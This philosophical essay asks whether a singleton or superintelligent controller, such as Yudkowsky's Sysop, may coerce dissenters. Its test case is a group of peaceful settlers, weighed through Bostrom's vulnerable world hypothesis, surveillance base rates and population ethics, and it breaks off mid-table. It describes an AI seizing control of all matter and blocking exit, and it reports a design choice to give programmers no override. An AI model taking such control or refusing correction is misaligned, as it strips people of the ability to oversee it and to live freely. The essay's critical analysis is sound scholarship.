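# Whether a Controlled Post-Singularity Order May Coerce Those Who Refuse It

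## A controlled order after the singularity and the people who refuse it

The singularity is the point at which artificial intelligence improves so fast and so far that human minds no longer direct events. Writers who take the idea seriously mostly focus on one possible product of it, a superintelligence, which is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Some of them expect that a superintelligence, or the people who command one, could bring the whole world under a single power, and that this power could prevent disasters that rival states and machines would sooner or later cause. But it would also have to restrain people who refuse to be part of it, including people who have harmed nobody. The question is whether preventing the disasters could justify that restraint.

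In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls such an order a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The concept is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It also does not have to feel like tyranny. Bostrom imagines a machine that is almost undetectable in daily life and enforces only a few background conditions while people pursue their own projects.

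Bostrom weighs the benefits of a singleton against its risks without advocating one. A singleton could solve coordination problems that may have no solution among many independent powers, such as arms races, a scramble for space that wastes resources everyone could have shared, or a technological lead that lets one group dominate the rest. But he argues that it would also concentrate risk. When an ordinary state turns bad, some of its people can emigrate, its neighbours can invade or overtake it, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance and mind control were good enough.

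On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach of Earth. Several singletons can coexist only if they are too far apart to affect one another. So a group that leaves for good but can still affect the people it left ends the order's status as a singleton.

The controller is whoever or whatever holds the deciding power in a controlled post-singularity order. It may be an AI, a government, or people who command an AI. A dissenter is anyone who refuses the controller's authority, whether by objecting, leaving, doing what it forbids or trying to replace it. Coercion is making someone act or refrain by threat or force. It includes making the forbidden act impossible, so a guard coerces a prisoner by locking the door as well as by pointing a gun at him. Autonomy is a person's capacity to direct her own life by her own judgement.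 Coercion can leave her autonomy nearly whole if it concerns a trifle, but can leave very little if it closes off the one thing she had built her life around.

### The Sysop Scenario

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described an unusually concrete design for a benevolent controller in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he wrote for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He called it the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer system. The text is mainly about Friendly AI, meaning AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He called the scenario "a side issue", an extreme use of Friendliness that shows how much depends on getting it right.

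In this scenario, programmers build a seed AI, a program designed to improve itself. It very quickly becomes superintelligent, which potentially gives it nearly absolute physical power over the world. If the programmers did their work well, the result is a Transition Guide, a Friendly AI that sees humanity through the singularity. The guide develops nanotechnology (machinery that works on matter at the molecular scale) by the fastest available route. It then builds or becomes the Sysop, which spreads its machinery across the Earth. Everyone alive can then choose to upload, moving their minds from brains to computers, and take a six-billionth share of the Solar System, based on a population of about six billion at the time. Or they can stay on "Old Earth", permanently or while they decide.

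The Sysop would be the operating system for all the matter in human space. Just as an ordinary operating system can prevent one program from writing into another's memory, the Sysop would prevent anyone from killing, harming or altering you without your explicit permission. Any attempt would fail, as an attempt to violate the conservation of momentum does. There would presumably be no police or punishment, since no crimes would occur.

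Within your own share you could do as you liked, and the Sysop would carry out your requests, up to and including making you superintelligent. For people who hate the feeling of interference, Yudkowsky suggests that the system could become transparent. You would do anything you wanted with the matter you controlled until you tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, and then you would get an error message. (He adds that this picture is far too human to be a serious forecast.)

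Besides murder, the Sysop would forbid using more than one's share of the Solar System's resources and uploading people against their will. Yudkowsky also suggests requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give that citizen a minimum amount of matter and computing power, so that people who copy themselves at electronic speed could not impoverish humanity. The Sysop would also protect minds that exist inside other people's computers. On a mailing list in March 2001, Justin Corwin asked whether he could simulate some roughly human-level minds for a game theory experiment that would hurt most of them and end with all of them being erased. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that Corwin could not run the simulation in enough detail to create citizens and would have to think about his problem more abstractly.

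As an alternative to a single system, Yudkowsky considers the independent, computer-run cities, called polises, where most of humanity lives in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. He points out that it takes only one aggressor to make a war, and that nobody knows whether attack or defence has the edge at the limit of technology. If attack does, the polises are not safe, and if defence does, the rulers of a "hell polis" can create and torture trillions of minds behind walls that no outsider can breach. Getting to a stable set of polises would also be dangerous. In his scenario, each new superintelligent AI founds its own polis. Most are good, a few are what he calls evil solipsists, and eventually one is an evil aggressor that consumes everyone not already behind the defences of an existing superintelligence.

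The hell polis and the deck of cards are different kinds of argument, and the difference matters for dissenters. The hell polis is a reason to protect victims whom people outside control might create among themselves. A peaceful group could in principle answer it by letting others see how it treats its members. The deck of cards is a reason to protect everybody else, and good conduct today can't rule out a dangerous card that nobody has turned over yet. The card argument also lacks an estimate of how rare the dangerous cards are. A deck with one ace in fifty-two cards and a deck with one ace in ten million will both turn up the ace eventually, but they hardly justify the same policy for the next thousand years.

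Yudkowsky defends trusting the Sysop by distinguishing absolute physical power from absolute social power. He argues that humans who gain physical power tend to seize social power too, because evolution gave them a tendency to abuse power. A mind that did not evolve need not have that tendency, so it could hold unlimited power and never use it in ways people would find obnoxious. He concedes that his verdict is "strictly contingent" on the claim that power corrupts only humans. A critic in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), an earlier round of the same dispute, asked how people would react if a government proposed to implant a chip in everyone to monitor their behaviour and correct it when they were about to harm each other. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the Sysop would block acts and leave minds alone, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that this controller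 will not behave like a government. The design had no remedy if that claim turned out to be false. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that he had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because the public anxiety it would cause seemed worse to him than the danger of not having one.

### Getting out

Corwin also asked why he couldn't just run away. Yudkowsky answered that a starship needs matter, and all the matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter". The travellers' tools would be too, as would anything they built with those tools at Centauri, though unmodified human bodies could probably stay free of it. The travellers might never notice any of this until one of them tried to torture another. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001), a defender of the scenario similarly pictured the Sysop travelling on a departing spaceship and warning everyone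 if it ran into something it could not handle. Yudkowsky also expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence on Old Earth, in case somebody started a hell polis or built a tormentable AI on a home computer.

Another correspondent, Jim Fehlinger, asked whether you could split off a universe of your own and leave the Sysop irrevocably behind, whether you could take a friend, and whether all the inhabitants could unanimously decide to leave together. In a second message, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) quoted these questions and did not answer them one by one, but he did allow for one exit. Under pressures strong enough to break the scenario, a Friendly superintelligence would conclude that the scenario no longer served Friendliness and would stop being a Sysop. People could then leave free of it. This would risk bringing torture back into the universe, but by hypothesis the alternative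 was extinction.

So people can leave only when the superintelligence judges that they should be able to. Nothing in the reply makes a wish to leave sufficient by itself, even if everyone shares it, though such wishes would count as evidence. Yudkowsky says the scenario is a prediction about what a Friendly AI would choose, and he lists claims that would, if true, lead it to choose several independent civilisations instead. Among them are that no one entity can be trusted with power, that it is unsafe to put all your eggs in one basket, and that the frustration of people who just hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises. He calls all of these factual statements, but his list also includes the claim that it is morally unacceptable to implement any single underlying moral rule, which does not look like a factual claim. Good results would not refute someone who thinks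 that nobody may rule her without her consent, because she is not making a prediction.

### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky (2001) soon withdrew the scenario because he could not get it across. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, posted to a mailing list on 6 December 2001, he told readers to consider it "junked". He complained that a substantial minority of people kept hearing "tribal chief", a ruler who grants favors selectively or meddles for the joy of it, however often he explained that a nonhuman mind need not act like one. He added that the scenario had only ever been one possible outcome of the singularity, given certain starting assumptions.

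That withdraws the description without changing the argument. Six minutes later, Yudkowsky forwarded to the same thread an older post of his defending the scenario. He had written there that the scenario was useful for showing that the danger of war between transhumans (beings well beyond human ability) has at least one comprehensible solution. If unrestricted technology for everyone turned out to be safe, nobody would need a Sysop; if not, "we know what to do about it". He also discussed a variant by Gordon Worley in which the same protections run as unconscious rules, without a mind to run them. Yudkowsky thought this variant would frighten people less but was less likely to come about. He argued that it makes no difference to the person whose act fails whether a mind or a physical law stopped it. That may be true of the person's experience, but it is less obviously true of their complaint,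 since a mind could have decided otherwise and someone can ask it for its reasons.

By 2008 Yudkowsky had shifted his emphasis, arguing in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that programmers must not write their own values into the AI. He wanted the AI to take its values from what humanity as a whole would settle on after reflection. He pictured a good outcome as a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it, but he thought he must not program even that outcome into the AI. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that many people would still see the attempt to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky has since turned to urging a global ban on superintelligence (*The Sysop and the Cassandra*, 2025).

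### Four kinds of dissenter

People can refuse a controller in quite different ways, and a justification for stopping some of them may not carry over to the rest.

Objectors deny the controller's right to rule, argue against it and perhaps decline its gifts, but they break none of its rules. The Sysop would not prevent them from doing anything they actually want to do, but they remain subject to its power.

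Leavers want to go where the controller cannot follow. They may not object to its rules, and may even intend to live by very similar ones. Corwin's fugitive in a starship is a leaver, and the Sysop lets him travel but does not let him become independent of it.

Rule-breakers want to do something the controller forbids. Whether the controller may coerce them depends a lot on the rule. The torturer is a rule-breaker, but so are Corwin, with his experiment, and someone who wants one more child than her stock of matter allows.

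Challengers want to replace the controller with another one, with themselves, or with nothing. In the 2000 dispute, a correspondent who signed himself "sayke" suggested that calling a choice dumb loses its meaning once people have no personal control. Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* that nobody has personal control, since people do not control their neurons or their environment, and that "maintaining control" just means using whichever tool has the best chance of working. This seems right about safety, but sayke may well have cared about something else. Every singleton has to defeat its challengers, because the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy is part of what makes it a singleton. A democratic singleton can let challengers vote its officials out of office, but it cannot let them set up a rival.

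One person can fit several of these categories, at once or in turn. For example, a leaver who founds an independent colony within reach of Earth becomes something like a challenger on arrival, whatever her intentions.

### The case for control in six premises

A frightening danger does not by itself justify coercing anybody. Someone who wants to defend a controller that stops dissenters needs all of the following:

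1. People outside the controller's power could cause a catastrophe, and only control reliably prevents it.
2. Preventing the catastrophe outweighs the harm to the people whom the controller coerces.
3. Their rights do not forbid the coercion.
4. The freedom they lose is a tolerable loss.
5. The controller has the authority to stop them.
6. The controller's errors will not be worse than the danger.

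If all six are true, the controller may coerce. This argument for coercion fails if any of them is false, although another argument might still succeed.

The early disputes about the Sysop already contain several of the premises in rough form. One participant in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001) posed premise 1 as a challenge, asking what stable state there is other than a Sysop or total death. A critic replied that stable states are dead states, and that an open, growing civilisation would suffer disasters but also produce countermeasures. The critic also worried that some threats may be impossible to identify in advance, so a civilisation that had given up dispersal for safety might have no survivors when one struck. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis is a more careful version of premise 1. It holds that some technologies would probably devastate any civilisation that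 lacks very strong policing and global governance. Premise 4 is the subject of the God Machine thought experiment, in which a computer prevents people from committing grave wrongs. Yudkowsky's claim about uncorrupted minds and Bostrom's warning that everything depends on one agency both bear on premise 6.

Premises 3 and 5 are easy to confuse. Even if two rival bodies could each stop a dissenter without violating her rights, that would not settle which of them, if either, may give the order.

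The premises can also hold for one kind of dissenter and fail for another. They fail for objectors because objecting kills nobody, so a controller that silenced them would have to argue separately that their speech leads to harm. At the other extreme, few people will want to defend the liberty of torturers. Peaceful leavers are the hard case because they have done nothing wrong and don't plan to, and the only reason to stop them is a chance that something terrible happens later.

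### The settlers' case

In this hypothetical case, with invented numbers, a controller governs everyone. Ten thousand peaceful people want to leave for a distant star system beyond its reach. There are ten billion other people. If the settlers go, there is a 1 in 10 million chance that their settlement causes a catastrophe, meaning the death of everyone outside it and the loss of their descendants. If the controller stops the settlers, each of them loses the equivalent of a tenth of a life.

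Counting only people now alive, the sums are short:

- Letting them go costs 10,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths.
- Stopping them costs 10,000 × 1/10 = 1,000 lives' worth of loss.

The numbers are deliberately chosen so that the two courses tie in the simplest sort of calculation, which means anything else a moral theory counts, such as descendants or rights, can decide between them. The tie also makes it easy to miss how different the two losses are. The settlers certainly lose something if the controller stops them. If it lets them go, there is a 1 in 10 million chance that everyone outside the settlement dies as a result, and otherwise nobody outside does.

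The estimated loss of a tenth of a life per settler is probably the least certain of the figures. A settler with other plans might lose much less, and one who has wanted nothing else since childhood might lose more. If the average loss were a fifth, the total loss from stopping them would double to the equivalent of 2,000 lives, and the same calculation would favour letting them go.

The catastrophe could come from an accident, a quarrel among the settlers' grandchildren, or a machine that someone builds in the settlement; the case doesn't specify which. It does assume that the settlement is beyond the controller's reach but can still reach Earth, since otherwise there would be no danger. The departure would therefore end what Bostrom calls the singleton. Yudkowsky's Sysop would deal with the settlers by travelling in the hull of their ship. This would be milder than keeping them at home,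 but it would deny the settlers the life beyond the controller's reach that they asked for.

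## The claim that only control prevents catastrophe

The settlers' case assumes that a departure could end in catastrophe. Premise 1 adds that only control reliably prevents one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives the most careful argument for a similar claim. His argument doesn't apply directly to the settlers, because he writes about governments rather than a superintelligent controller and doesn't discuss people who want to leave.

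Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we haven't drawn one yet because we have been lucky.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass. Szilard could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled physicists would wonder why, and some would guess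 right. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, bombers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and are executed on the spot if caught with banned materials.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition now. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world also lacks a reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests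 are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and while many are largely self-interested, a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts more than a decade. As a share of population, a death toll of 15 per cent would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. The catastrophe in the settlers' case is far worse, since it kills everyone outside the settlement, so evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis isn't automatically evidence for a catastrophe on that scale. He chose a lower threshold because he wants to know when a danger would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government,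 and he thinks something well short of extinction would be enough.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Neither his urn metaphor nor Yudkowsky's deck of cards includes an estimate of the odds.

### Four types of vulnerability

The glass-and-battery bomb, or "easy nukes", is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will probably cause devastation. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each incident does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in the same time that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

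In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. The Cold War became more stable once each superpower had submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whoever struck first would survive and the other side would not. Each side might then attack for fear that the other would strike first. He notes that a race to build superintelligence could have a similar structure, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful.

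In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), ordinary activity causes the catastrophe, without any madman or superpower. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, everyday driving, farming and manufacturing might have warmed the Earth by 15 or 20 degrees. No single person's emissions would have mattered, and everyone would have had a reason to keep emitting.

The last type is accidents (Type-0). Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. Physicists think the chance is negligible, but experts make mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the bomb's designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

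Accidents pose a problem for premise 1. In accidents as Bostrom defines them, the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the harms. A controller with the same beliefs would go ahead too. It would have to be better informed or more cautious than the people it controls, and having power over them doesn't guarantee either. The Sysop's critic who defended dispersal therefore has a point, and the settlers would provide that dispersal.

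### Why deterrence and persuasion fall short

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police them extremely effectively, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help but aren't enough.

Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. Slowing a dangerous technology helps if a defence is on its way, but it only delays the danger if the means of destruction keep their advantage indefinitely.

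Changing motives looks more promising when only a few people need to change. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rival superpowers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives looks hopeless against Type-1 vulnerabilities, some of which a single willing person could trigger. Bostrom suggests that halving the size of the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from these vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

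That figure is well below half because devastation requires some minimum number of destroyers. Halving their number prevents it only if too few remain, whereas halving the number of murderers ought to halve the number of murders. Nobody knows what the minimum is. In a world of 8 billion people, devastation means 1.2 billion deaths. If a new weapon lets each user kill a billion people, two users are enough, but if it lets each kill a million, it takes 1,200. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for the minimum as roughly equally likely. He doesn't show a calculation, but one is easy to reconstruct. Halving a number reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the minimum could lie anywhere in a range of three orders of magnitude, halving the number of destroyers prevents devastation in at most about 0.3/3, or 10 per cent, of cases. If the range covers six orders of magnitude,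 it does so in about 5 per cent.

The same reasoning suggests that a moderate amount of control may not be enough. Police who stop half of all attacks achieve about as much as a campaign that halves the number of attackers. Even police who stop 90 per cent reduce the number by only one order of magnitude, which covers between a sixth and a third of the range. So control has to be nearly perfect before it removes most of the risk, and a society could give up much of its privacy for little safety.

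Deterrence fails against members of the apocalyptic residual because they would act even if they were certain to get caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this sense, but he offers no data for this.

### What Bostrom's remedy would involve

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer to explain or send someone to investigate. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP.

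Global governance would deal with states that have their own reasons to act dangerously, and with states that refuse to monitor their citizens. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to opt out of this monitoring, whether because it values personal freedom or because its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. An independent settlement would presumably be in the same position if it could build the same pathogen and send it back.

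Bostrom thinks that the two remedies together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but he expressly doesn't assess whether they would be worth having. He mentions that surveillance could protect despots or make people blandly conventional, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative, but he doesn't weigh these dangers against the benefits. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it, so it is a mistake to cite him as having shown that the world needs a singleton.

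His argument is also limited on policing, where it supports only the capacity to suppress activities that a very large supermajority very strongly disapproves of. Blowing up a city qualifies, but complaining about the controller doesn't, at least in any society worth protecting, and peaceful emigration probably doesn't either. To use the argument against the settlers, a defender of control has to show that the controller cannot stop people from destroying cities without also stopping people from emigrating.

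### Torres and Yudkowsky on the need for a single power

Bostrom expects governments to get better at watching people because cameras and automated analysis keep getting cheaper. He and the philosopher Torres both worry that technologies with peaceful and destructive uses are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented offensive power. Some scholars conclude that liberal states should become a little less liberal and monitor their citizens on a large scale. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) objects that the spread of offensive power will also make states worse at enforcing the law, so the states that most need mass surveillance may be the least able to impose it. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and based on a social contract made after the singularity.

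If Torres is right, control by ordinary governments isn't enough, and premise 1 becomes a claim specifically about superintelligent controllers. But this depends on whether offensive power spreads faster than surveillance improves, and Torres and Bostrom disagree about that. Torres also claims only that no other escape is plausible from our present vantage point. A superintelligence that could run the world could presumably also look for alternatives to running it. The argument is more convincing as a reason to work on making superintelligence safe, which is how Torres uses it.

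Yudkowsky (2008) worries about what many independent powers would do even if none of them wanted to destroy the world. *Singletons Rule OK* imagines many entities with full control over the matter around them, any of which could attack any other. They would spend huge amounts of energy on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they would also race to seize the resources of space, using up much of those resources in the process. The winners would be those that did little except seize resources and send out copies of themselves to seize more. A sadist could also run a hell polis with a septillion captive minds in it.

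Very little of this is a catastrophe in the sense of the settlers' case, since people outside could go on living. The complaint is mostly about waste, and how bad the waste is depends on how one counts the good lives that could have existed instead. The torture is more serious, but it is a reason to protect the settlers from each other rather than to protect everyone else.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is also milder than his title. He says that a satisfactory future needs a singleton or at least certain "stable global properties" that prevent the waste and the torture. If no AI can improve fast enough to take over, he proposes that uploaded minds set up a constitutional operating system under majority control. Inspections that every settlement agreed to before leaving might also provide some of the stable properties he wants. Such an arrangement could count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad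 definition, but the settlers have more reason to care whether anyone may force them to agree to it.

He was replying to Hanson (2008), who warned in *Total Tech Wars* that a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does. If you think the other side will accept only total victory, you stop cooperating and start arming, and so do they. Hanson pointed out that the vast majority of conflicts in our society take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do the losers much harm. Hanson later granted that we might well want a singleton if we could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one.

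Yudkowsky answered that beliefs make the difference only when technology is "somewhat steep", so that one participant will pull ahead unless they all share their discoveries. He thought AI had upward cliffs, where a single further discovery would let somebody take over the world whatever anyone had believed beforehand. Hanson said he was still waiting for an argument for this. Even if Yudkowsky is right about AI, Hanson's point applies to a controller that is already in place. If it treats every departure as the start of a war, it gives the settlers a reason to arm, and it may then cite their weapons as proof that it was right.

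### Few people want mass destruction

The most obvious objection to premise 1 is that hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people. Bostrom replies that some fraction of people would commit any act, however immoral or self-defeating, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen, and that in a large enough population even a tiny fraction is too many people. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

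Those groups show that the apocalyptic residual isn't empty, but not that it contains one person in a million. If the true figure were one in 100 million, a world of 8 billion would have 80 such people instead of 8,000. On the order-of-magnitude reasoning above, an error of that size covers between a third and two thirds of the range, so it would matter a lot for most technologies but very little for one that let a single person kill everybody.

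People who want mass destruction must also be able to cause it, and there is little direct measurement of how fast that ability is spreading. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons. In biology, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 laboratory novices attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. The group with AI was no more likely to complete the whole series of tasks, although it did somewhat better on several of them. This is reassuring about novices using those models, but it is much weaker evidence about people with some training or about the more capable models that have appeared since.

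Experts also disagree about the danger from states, which have for decades had the means to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on recorded near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. He also cites prominent scholars who think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. If experts disagree this much about a period that is over, no one could come close to estimating a figure like the settlers' 1 in 10 million from evidence.

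### Defence, maps and resentment

Defence may keep pace with attack. Bostrom allows for this, since a vulnerability closes once there is an affordable way to stop the weapon from causing unacceptable damage. But he doubts that such a defence will always arrive in time, or that there will always be one. Distance may not help much against the settlers. An attack from another star would take years to arrive, but so would the light from its launch, so an attack travelling at close to the speed of light would arrive with little warning.

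In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as essentially random, like drawing from an urn, and then regulating whatever comes out. Because engineers can trace how technologies depend on one another, he thinks researchers could map them, including ones that nobody has built yet, and identify the dangerous branches in advance. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to an owner faced with tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic has a rough map of which parts do what and which tend to fail.

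Ćirković responds to the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map by listing mistaken predictions of impossibility, such as Orville Wright's that no flying machine would fly from New York to Paris. These examples show that pessimists can be wrong, but they give no particular reason to think that they are wrong about this. A car mechanic has also seen thousands of cars break down, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation draw a black ball. A good map of dangerous technologies would also help people who want to cause harm, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

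Still, the proposal weakens the "only" in premise 1, especially if the controller is superintelligent and could presumably draw a far better map than human researchers. If the map showed that all the dangerous technologies need some rare material, for instance, the controller could guard that material and leave people alone.

Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group, so we should ask what turns people into members. He thinks totalitarianism accounts for a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He worries that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalise people in the same way, even if the authorities mean well.

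A character in a novel is weak evidence of how many people control would radicalise, and Ćirković gives no rates. Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that the added risk would be small, because if halving the residual cuts the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should add only about as much. A defender of control could also reply that a good enough controller would stop the newly radicalised people too. These replies are weakest when control is new and patchy, since people would then have both a grievance and an opportunity. They are also weak for a small group with no destroyers in it, because ten thousand peaceful settlers are more likely to produce recruits once they have lost what they most wanted.

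### From dangerous people to dissenters

Suppose that Bostrom's one in a million is right after all. Among 8 billion people, 8,000 are then dangerous. Suppose too that the controller has a test that catches all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else:

- Dangerous people flagged: 8,000
- Innocent people flagged: (8,000,000,000 − 8,000) × 0.001 ≈ 8,000,000

The test flags 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous one, so someone it flags has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, even though the test sounds very accurate.

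Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions a policy of detaining anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. The test misses both standards by a factor of about ten. To meet them, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. (Bostrom is predicting what frightened people would support, which leaves open whether they would be right.)

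A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. Together, the two would leave only about 8,000 innocent people under suspicion. But in practice, an odd loner who wrongly fails one test is likely to fail the other too.

It also matters what happens to the people the test flags. Imprisoning eight million people would be an enormous injustice, but giving them follow-up interviews might be tolerable if the alternative were losing several cities. Bostrom suggests intermediate options, such as denying people under weak suspicion access to dangerous equipment, or making only people on a watch list wear the tags. The full Panopticon avoids some of the problem by watching what people do, since assembling a bomb is much better evidence than having an unusual personality. But even if each of 8 billion people did something that looked suspicious just once in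 ten years, officers would still receive over two million alerts a day.

Dissent is a far worse test of whether someone is dangerous than the hypothetical test. Suppose that 1 per cent of the population, or 80 million people, refuse the controller's authority in some way, and that dangerous people are ten times as likely as the average person to do so. Then 800 of the 8,000 dangerous people are dissenters. A controller that coerced every dissenter would coerce about 100,000 people for each dangerous one it caught, and would miss the other 7,200 dangerous people. Even if every dangerous person were a dissenter, only one dissenter in 10,000 would be dangerous. So accepting that the apocalyptic residual exists, and that the controller should stop it, does not yet give anyone a reason to coerce people for dissenting.

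If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of the 10,000 settlers does. If the controller tested them, it would wrongly hold back about ten people. Counting each as a tenth of a life, the harm would equal the loss of one life, compared with 1,000 for stopping everybody.

But the test can only find people who are dangerous now. If the settlement grew to a billion people with the same range of motives, about 1,000 of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual, all born long after the ship had left. If each had the means to destroy everyone outside, the chance of catastrophe would be far higher than 1 in 10 million. The figure in the settlers' case therefore holds only if the settlement would police itself well or if striking the Earth from another star would be very hard. A defender of control who doubts both can argue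 for it without suspecting any of the settlers, and the argument would apply equally to 10,000 people who had all passed the test.

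## How population ethics weighs future lives against those coerced

Even if the controller could make a catastrophe less likely by stopping the settlers, it might still do more harm than good. Premise 2 denies this, and the simplest way to test it is with a sum. Coercion does more good than harm if

*p* × *V* > *n* × *h*

Here *p* is the amount by which coercion reduces the chance of a catastrophe, *V* is the number of lives lost if a catastrophe happens, *n* is the number of people the controller coerces, and *h* is the loss to each of them as a fraction of a life. In the settlers' case, both sides equal 1,000 if *V* includes only the ten billion people alive outside the settlement.

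*p* is easy to overestimate because it measures the difference that coercion makes, which can be much smaller than the danger itself. Suppose that stopping the settlers leaves an even chance that another group will take their place and pose the same danger. Stopping them then achieves half as much, and the sum favours letting them go. The sum also treats ten people who each lose a tenth of a life as equivalent to one death, and it leaves out any right against coercion. But most of the disagreement is about *V*, because a catastrophe would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later.

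### How many lives are at stake

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people believe the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

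Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates that there could be 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length if at least a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years. He calls this his most conservative estimate, since it ignores space colonisation and minds that run on computers. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give much larger figures, assuming that self-replicating probes could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars and that no other civilisation is out there.

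In the settlers' case, these estimates have the following effect:

| Lives lost in a catastrophe | What the estimate covers | Expected loss if the settlers go | Chance of catastrophe at which the two courses tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | People now alive | 1,000 | 1 in 10⁷ |
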